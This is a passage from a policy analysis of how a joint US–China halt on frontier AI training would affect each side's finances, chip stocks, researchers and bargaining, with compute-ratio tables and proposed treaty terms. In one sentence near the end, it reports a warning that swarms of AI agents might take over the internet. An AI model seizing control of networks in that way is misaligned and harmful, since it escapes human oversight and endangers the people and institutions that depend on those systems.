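| Tax breaks for the same companies | 367 billion yuan (2022) | 308 billion yuan (2025) |
| Government purchasing | 4.1% of GDP (2016) | 2.5% of GDP (2024) |

Industrial and information technology companies lost the most in subsidies in 2024, though they had also gained the most in earlier years. Some of the cuts were deliberate, because Beijing wanted to stop cities from subsidising too many factories in the same industry. But the government also had less to spend. Its combined budget deficit reached 9 per cent of GDP in 2025.

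Guidance funds also fell short. A study of 1,849 of them, cited by DiPippo and colleagues, found that by 2021 only 26 per cent had reached their target size and only about a third had made any investment. Cities often pledged money they could not deliver. Suppose a national fund puts 3 billion yuan into a regional fund and expects 4 billion from the city and 3 billion from private investors. If the city finds only half its share and a halt scares off the private investors, the fund has 5 billion yuan to invest instead of 10 billion.

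The central government is in a much stronger position. It can issue more bonds, and the large state banks raise trillions of yuan a year for strategic industries. China also already spends heavily on industrial policy, at 1.7 per cent of GDP in 2019 by one conservative estimate, compared with 0.39 per cent in the United States.

Beijing could therefore replace what the cities can't pay, but it would have to decide quickly to do so. In January 2026 it introduced national rules for guidance funds, with lists of permitted and forbidden investments and a yearly check on where the money goes. DiPippo and colleagues think it is too early to tell whether the rules are improving investment decisions. The rules would at least make it easier for Beijing to redirect the funds during a pause.

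### Half-empty data centres

China has already spent heavily on computing capacity that is mostly unused. Reuters (2025) reported estimates from four sources in July that data centres were running at about 20 to 30 per cent of capacity. State investment in such centres rose from 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion in 2024. Investors and local governments often built without checking demand because they expected the government and state-owned companies to become customers, much as Kornai would have predicted.

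More recent figures are only slightly better. Huxiu's *全国500座智算中心* (2026) reports that China had more than 500 AI computing centres in use by June 2026 and nearly 400 more planned or under construction. One research institute put average use at about 30 per cent. A government-linked academy found that customers used 1.4 billion of the 3.8 billion chip-hours available in 2025, or 36.8 per cent. Local governments judge these projects by the money invested and the number of racks installed, rather than by the price of an hour of computing, which is what customers care about.

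Another, higher estimate is that up to 80 per cent of Chinese data centres may be idle. 董 points out that this figure mixes ordinary data centres with those built for AI. People also measure use in different ways. One AI centre in western China had equipment in less than half of its racks and used less than 30 per cent of what it had installed, so it was using less than 15 per cent of its planned capacity. It cost more than 30 million yuan a year to run.

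Meanwhile, the best chips are scarce. Alibaba's chief executive says hardly any chips in its cloud servers are idle. An executive at Tencent's cloud business estimated in November that demand for computing was growing three times as fast as supply, according to Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say*. Much of the unused capacity doesn't suit what customers need. Liang (2026), in *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short*, blames incompatible software and poor scheduling. Many cities also planned their centres for training, but most customers now want inference.

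During a pause, Alibaba and Tencent could move their own advanced chips from training to inference, and would then need to rent less computing from others. Local centres could lose some of their few customers. Their owners might keep them open for political reasons, and a few cities would probably find new uses for them. Zhengzhou, for example, has given local technology companies vouchers for free computing, according to Sixth Tone.

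Even if every centre stayed open, most would be of limited use when training resumed. A centre with 1,000 chips has 1 per cent of what a 100,000-chip training run needs. Beijing wants to connect public computing centres across the country by 2028, but Reuters found that differences between Nvidia's chips and Chinese ones make them hard to combine. Slow links to remote western sites would be another obstacle.

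Beijing has also been selective about which projects it funds. Officials cancelled more than 100 data-centre projects in the 18 months to July 2025, compared with 11 in 2023. The national planning agency banned local governments from taking part in small data-centre projects and began requiring evidence that someone would buy the computing power. If it applied that requirement during a pause, it would probably approve fewer new centres.

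### Four hundred failed carmakers

Electric cars are the best precedent for an industry that grew stronger while most of its companies failed. Wang counts 500 Chinese ventures that started between 2015 and 2019 with subsidies, tax breaks and easy licences. About 400 of these ventures closed when the government began to withdraw the subsidies in 2020. Price wars forced the survivors to cut costs, which helped them sell abroad. In 2025 BYD sold 2.26 million battery-electric cars and Tesla sold 1.64 million.

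Chinese AI has already gone through part of the same process. By mid-2023 the country had at least 130 large language models, many of them nearly identical. Competition cut the price of using them by more than 90 per cent, and some developers gave up or moved into other businesses. About 80,000 Chinese AI companies of all kinds have dissolved or deregistered in the past two years. The government didn't save them, and the industry kept growing.

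This supports one part of the asymmetry argument. If a halt bankrupted several Chinese labs, Beijing might well accept the losses and still end up with a strong industry. It also suggests the state would not protect every team. If the four leading independent labs survived at the same rate as the carmakers, only about one would be left. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, since these four have already outlasted most of their early rivals.

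The comparison is also weaker because carmakers could improve their cars throughout the shake-out, and customers chose the winners. Under a binding halt, no lab could win by training a better model. The labs with the most cash, the best products built on existing models or the best connections would survive, and these might not be the labs with the strongest training teams.

### When the state drives money away

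State support can also turn into pressure with little warning. In the years before the crackdown on technology companies, Chinese AI received heavy investment and faced minimal regulation, a period the Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls the "Go-Go Era". The 2021 crackdown then spread from Alibaba to Tencent, Meituan and others, and regulators had DiDi's apps removed from app stores.

Venture investment in Chinese AI fell by two-thirds over the next two years, and in 2025 it was still less than half its 2021 level. The crackdown was only one cause. Tension with Washington was already driving foreign investors away, and venture funding also fell in many other countries as interest rates rose. But the crackdown showed investors that Beijing could change the rules for an entire industry within months.

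State investors filled much of the gap. They supplied more than 90 per cent of committed capital in China's private-equity market in 2025, up from just under 79 per cent in 2021 (Chen, 2026, *How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips*). Other investors eventually came back to AI. By June 2026 the boom was producing a new unicorn, a private company worth at least $1 billion, every five days (Dina, 2026, *China’s AI funding surge mints a unicorn every 5 days*).

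That recovery took about five years, much longer than a two-year halt. A pause would have an end date and would also bind American labs, so investors might react less strongly to it than they did to the crackdown. But if they saw it as the start of another campaign against private technology companies, they could stay away long after training resumed, and Beijing would have to pay for much more than the halt.

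### Where the money would go

If Beijing signed a pause, its funds would still need something to invest in. RAND's *Full Stack*, a 2025 study of Chinese AI policy, found that policymakers favour chips, robots and practical applications. It also found that the shortage of computing power forces Chinese companies to choose between using their resources to improve their models now and using them to become less vulnerable to sanctions later. A pause would rule out much of the first option, so more money would probably go into Chinese chips.

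Robots would be another obvious destination for the money. Chinese companies that build robots and other machines guided by AI raised about 50 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2025, and provinces already compete to subsidise them, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Embodied Intelligence*. A mayor who needs results in three years would have much more to show visitors at a robot factory than with a team waiting for permission to train a model. The new rules for guidance funds would also discourage managers from paying for work that Beijing had just agreed to stop, because they could do badly in the yearly check.

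The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* disputes the view that Beijing cares little about the frontier. It argues that the government treats practical uses of AI and the pursuit of human-level AI as parts of one project. If so, Beijing would see the training teams as a strategic asset and try to keep them together.

Funding Zhipu and MiniMax through a pause would cost the state relatively little. At their latest rate, the two companies spend roughly 8 billion yuan a year on research, a third of what the state put into data centres in 2024. Much of that research spending probably pays for computing they wouldn't need during a pause.

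Beijing might not need to pay. DiPippo and colleagues describe its shift from spending to giving orders, which moves the cost onto companies. State bodies hold stakes of 1 to 2 per cent in companies including ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, with special rights such as vetoes or board seats. Officials could press these companies to keep their own training teams and perhaps hire researchers from labs that failed.

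The companies could pay their researchers more easily during a pause than they can today. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together made $20 billion of capital investments in the second quarter of 2026, more than twice as much as a year earlier, and for the first time all three spent more cash than they brought in. A pause would let them buy fewer chips for training, and a few thousand researchers cost very little compared with those chips. Keeping the researchers practiced at training new models would be harder, since most of them would probably spend the two years on robots, applications and making existing models cheaper to run.

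## Who would be stronger when training resumes?

A country would need three things when training resumed: usable chips, teams that could still run a large training job, and the ability to raise money again. Finance can preserve or lose all three. Chips are the easiest to count, so the comparison starts with them:

computing ratio afterwards = ratio before × (share America retains ÷ share China retains)

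Suppose America starts a halt with five times China's computing power, and financial trouble leaves America with 60 per cent of its capacity while China keeps 95 per cent. The ratio would fall to 5 × 0.60 ÷ 0.95, or about 3.2 to 1. For the two countries to be level, America's capacity would have to fall to 19 per cent of its starting level.

If a country adds chips during the halt, its "retained" share can exceed 100 per cent. If China doubled the 95 per cent it kept, it would have 190 per cent of its original stock, and the ratio would drop to about 1.6 to 1. The doubling halves the ratio, while the whole difference in endurance cut it by 37 per cent. Growth during a halt therefore matters more than endurance, but the asymmetry argument is mostly about endurance.

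### The ratio in 2026

The five-to-one figure matches *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which gave America about 75 per cent of the computing power in its dataset and China 15 per cent. The gap has widened since. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72 per cent of the AI computing power added since 2022 in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips China makes itself. That is a ratio of 7.2 to 1. *America and China*, Dan Wang's November essay for Freedom Frequency, also gives a ratio of roughly seven.

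America's share of new chips is still rising. It reached 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to 商傳媒's *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成* (2026). China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips by number, but many of them are less powerful.

Smuggling makes the Chinese total uncertain. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and any they rented abroad. That was about 1 million H100-equivalents, a unit that measures computing power by the number of Nvidia H100 chips needed to match it. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in another 290,000 to 1.6 million by then, with a median estimate of 660,000. Adding them gives a ratio of American to Chinese computing power between 6 and 12 to 1, or 9 to 1 at the median.

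*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) adds newer evidence of smuggling, reporting that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. That would be roughly a million chips if each used about as much power as an H100, including its share of the cooling. A ratio of 7.2 to 1 in America's favour is therefore a reasonable starting point. If America retained 60 per cent and China 95, the ratio would fall to 4.5 to 1. With China still at 95 per cent, the two would be level only if America retained 13 per cent.

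### How many chips America could lose

Sixty per cent is probably much too low for chips. Other companies would keep using a bankrupt lab's chips, and most of the chips wouldn't change owner, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their computing power. Five American hyperscalers own more than 70 per cent of the world's total.

AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimated that OpenAI had 5 to 10 per cent of the world's advanced computing power. The higher figure would be about 14 per cent of America's total. Even if OpenAI failed and every chip it used were scrapped, America would keep about 86 per cent. Nobody is likely to scrap working chips, because they are scarce. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, found that chip production now limits how fast companies can add computing power, and that new factories take years to build. A halt would ease the shortage, but the chips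 could still serve customers.

Chips would also age during a halt. If a tenth of the chips in each country broke down, the ratio of American to Chinese computing power wouldn't change. It would change if only one country could afford replacements, or if one bought much better chips than the other.

China would struggle to add chips quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will produce 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 23 million. The Hudson Institute cites a separate estimate that Huawei will make 1 to 2 per cent as much advanced computing capacity as the United States this year.

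Huawei's main constraint is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip. Chinese companies stockpiled foreign memory before American controls took effect in December 2024, but they will probably use it up this year. With only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, Huawei could make about 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028. Other Chinese chip designers, which compete for the same memory, might add about 500,000 more a year. On these assumptions, Chinese companies could make at most about 3 million H100-equivalents during a two-year halt.

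### The three pauses

The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Adding Nvidia's 23 million and other companies' chips from 2026 gives a reasonable round figure of 50 million for the start of 2027. America's 72 per cent share would be 36 million and China's 10 per cent would be 5 million.

In the table, China adds 0.3 million H100-equivalents during a 90-day wait. In a two-year halt, it loses 5 per cent of its chips and adds 3 million H100-equivalents, except in the last row. Amounts in the table are in millions.

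| Case | America | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the pause | 36.0 | 5.0 | 7.2 |
| 90-day wait, America buys nothing | 36.0 | 5.3 | 6.8 |
| Two-year halt, America retains 90% and each year buys a quarter of what Nvidia made in 2026 | 43.9 | 7.75 | 5.7 |
| Two-year halt, America retains 90% and buys nothing | 32.4 | 7.75 | 4.2 |
| Two-year halt, America retains 60% and buys nothing | 21.6 | 7.75 | 2.8 |
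| Two-year halt, America retains 60% and buys nothing, China doubles what it kept | 21.6 | 9.5 | 2.3 |

America stays ahead in every row, including the last two, which use very pessimistic assumptions about American finance. For the doubling in the last row, China would need 4.75 million new chips, probably far more than it could make, and would have to import or smuggle the rest.

An open-ended halt is more dangerous for America. After ten years, today's chips would be nearly worthless, so the ratio of American to Chinese computing power would depend on what each country had bought recently. In a very optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. Nvidia could make nearly 100 million a year by 2028 if demand continued. But if a halt cut American purchases to a tenth of that, China could add more computing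 power each year than America. It would then eventually overtake America, even if every American lab had survived.

### What could reverse the result

The two-year result depends heavily on whether American investors return. If they trusted the restart date, they might pay for new chips before the halt ended. America would need to buy only about half of Nvidia's 2026 output each year to keep the ratio at roughly seven to one. If it bought more, it would end the halt with a larger lead than it had at the start.

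Even investors who waited until the pause ended could catch up quickly. The world's AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that rate, a country that had lost 40 per cent of its chips would replace them in about five months. It would take longer if chipmakers had closed production lines or cancelled factories during the pause, so their finances matter as well as the labs'.

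National totals can also be misleading, because a lab can only train with the chips it controls. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that China needs only enough chips in one place for one lab to match American models, not as many as America has. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, China puts two-thirds of its computing power into a single national project. After a two-year halt, two-thirds of China's 7.75 million H100-equivalents would be about 5.2 million, while an American lab with a seventh of America's 32.4 million would have about 4.6 million. China could therefore have the best-equipped lab in the world despite having about a quarter of America's computing power.

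Concentrating China's chips would be hard in practice. Many sit in small, scattered data centres, and Huawei's large new site in Inner Mongolia has only about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2. Software is another obstacle. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips, it couldn't complete a training run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. A two-year halt would give Huawei time to improve the software, but few large training runs to test it on. In America, a financial shock could concentrate chips by leading labs to merge, leaving fewer labs but at least one that is better equipped.

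A lab could lose its researchers more easily than its chips during a pause. According to Freedom Frequency's essay, many Chinese researchers work in America because they earn more and have access to more computing power. A pause would reduce both attractions, because labs often pay partly in shares, which would lose value, and nobody could use the chips for frontier training.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that America has 1,000 people who can run a frontier training job and China has 400. If 200 of the Americans lose their jobs and join other American companies that keep them in practice, the ratio stays at 2.5 to 1. If they leave the field, it falls to 2 to 1. If they all move to Chinese labs, it falls to about 1.3 to 1, because each move takes a researcher from America and adds one to China. Whether Google or Alibaba hired a failed lab's researchers could therefore matter more than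 who got its chips.

American labs would find it easier to raise money again. Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Labs with large revenues could point to them when seeking investment after a halt, and could pay for part of the restart themselves. Beijing could put money in faster if it chose to, but money alone wouldn't get Chinese labs the advanced chips that American rules keep from them.

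### Trump's objection

President Trump rejected the calls for a slowdown on 13 September, the day after Amodei published his essay. Superville and Tang (2026) report in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* that he accepted some need for "guardrails" but worried about giving up America's lead. "Whoever wins AI wins," he told reporters. He later wrote on social media that only China was happy about a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and told a conference that fears of robots taking over the world were a "hoax", according to The News International.

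The best case for his position, which doesn't depend on a conspiracy or a hoax, is that America would probably lose its lead in models even if no American lab lost any money. American labs' models are only six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones, and under a cap near today's best models, Chinese labs would probably catch up well within two years. If inspectors missed a secret Chinese project, America might even be behind when training resumes.

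Trump's critics in the industry also accept that America's lead matters. Anthropic has described a possible 2028 in which China catches up with or overtakes America, authoritarian governments shape the rules for AI, and the best models allow large-scale automated repression. Amodei's September essay warned that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger". So his disagreement with Trump is over how to protect America's lead.

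One reply is that a lead in models comes largely from advantages that a pause would leave in place. If American and Chinese models were equally good when training resumed, but America had four times the computing power, it could run more experiments and train larger models, and would probably pull ahead again. This reply is much weaker if China concentrates its chips in one lab, or if the pause lasts so long that Chinese chip production catches up.

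Another reply is that a lead is valuable partly because a country can use it. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues for extending the American lead to gain more time to manage risks and more leverage in international negotiations. This supports Trump's wish to stay ahead, but it also gives him a reason to negotiate while he is ahead. A president who always refused to slow down would not use the extra time.

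The objection is strongest against America pausing alone, since Chinese labs could then overtake American ones. If a halt binds both countries, the objection's strength depends on how well inspectors can detect cheating and how dangerous the next models are. Amodei warned that swarms of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months unless developers slowed down. If so, a lead of six to nine months offers little protection. Trump considers the danger imaginary, and if he is right, a pause would not be worth even a small loss of relative strength.

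For now, Trump's view is the one that counts in Washington. In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) expected Congress to remain divided and thought serious safety legislation or global cooperation unlikely before a major incident.

### What Chinese officials have said

Beijing's public response to Amodei's essay was hostile, but it didn't rule out a joint slowdown. In the essay, Amodei had also asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad, according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

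On 14 September, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded to a question about the essay by saying that all parties should work together on AI and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) also reports that the head of China's Ministry of State Security had recently called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. President Xi Jinping has called for a global framework for governing AI, but none of these remarks commits China to a halt.

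The state-run newspaper Global Times was blunter and called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. The editorial shows which part of the proposal Beijing's media chose to attack, though it isn't a government position. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told Castillo and Chan that Beijing would ask what cooperation on safety means if Washington also restricts China's access to advanced chips.

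The computing ratio explains why this is so hard to settle. If the export controls stayed in place during a halt, China would have to accept a large disadvantage until the halt ended. But selling chips to China would be one of the quickest ways for America to lose its lead. In the row of the table where America keeps buying some chips, it finishes 5.7 to 1 ahead. If China also got 1 million imported H100-equivalents, the ratio would fall to 5 to 1. America would have to lose 5 million of its own for the ratio to fall that far.

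A limited sale of chips might still be worthwhile if it persuaded China to sign the agreement. For example, Washington could allow chips only into data centres that inspectors already audited, and stop deliveries if China broke the agreement. That offer would be hard to make now. Nvidia was preparing to sell its H200 chips to China in April, but Nanos and colleagues report that Washington has since tightened its policies and that more legislation is on the way. In a long halt, tight controls give China more reason to develop its own chips, a risk that Chatham House also raises.

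### Terms that would narrow a financial gap

Negotiators could also directly reduce the difference in how long American and Chinese labs could hold out financially. A fixed end date would help American labs most, since they depend more on investors' expectations. But slow growth after a pause would cost them more than the delay itself, so the agreement would need to set the rules for the restart as well as its date.

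Investors would probably trust a limit that expired automatically more than one that stayed until governments agreed to lift it. But safety researchers might not be ready by the expiry date. Governments could keep the right to extend the limit by six months at a time, up to a stated maximum, so lenders could plan for the longest case. A firm date would help China too, because investors in a start-up that had missed its listing deadline would have more reason to wait.

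Allowing inference to continue matters more to America than to China because American labs earn much more from it. With no revenue, the weaker lab in the runway calculation would run out of cash in about 15 months at its current spending, or somewhat later once it stopped paying to serve customers. Zhipu and MiniMax would lose much less income. A halt to training alone might leave the financial gap fairly small, but a ban on using existing models would widen it.

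Compensation would do the most good if it went to research teams. If the government paid the full cost of keeping 1,000 key researchers together, at $2 million each a year, it would spend $4 billion over two years, compared with $94 billion to cover half of Anthropic's computing bill. Labs could qualify by having the researchers do safety work and small permitted training runs, which would also keep them in practice.

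China could easily match such payments, so they needn't cause a dispute. But subsidies for new chips could change the computing ratio during the halt and make each government suspect the other of preparing to break out. The agreement could allow both governments to pay for staff and existing data centres, but require them to declare every large purchase of new chips.
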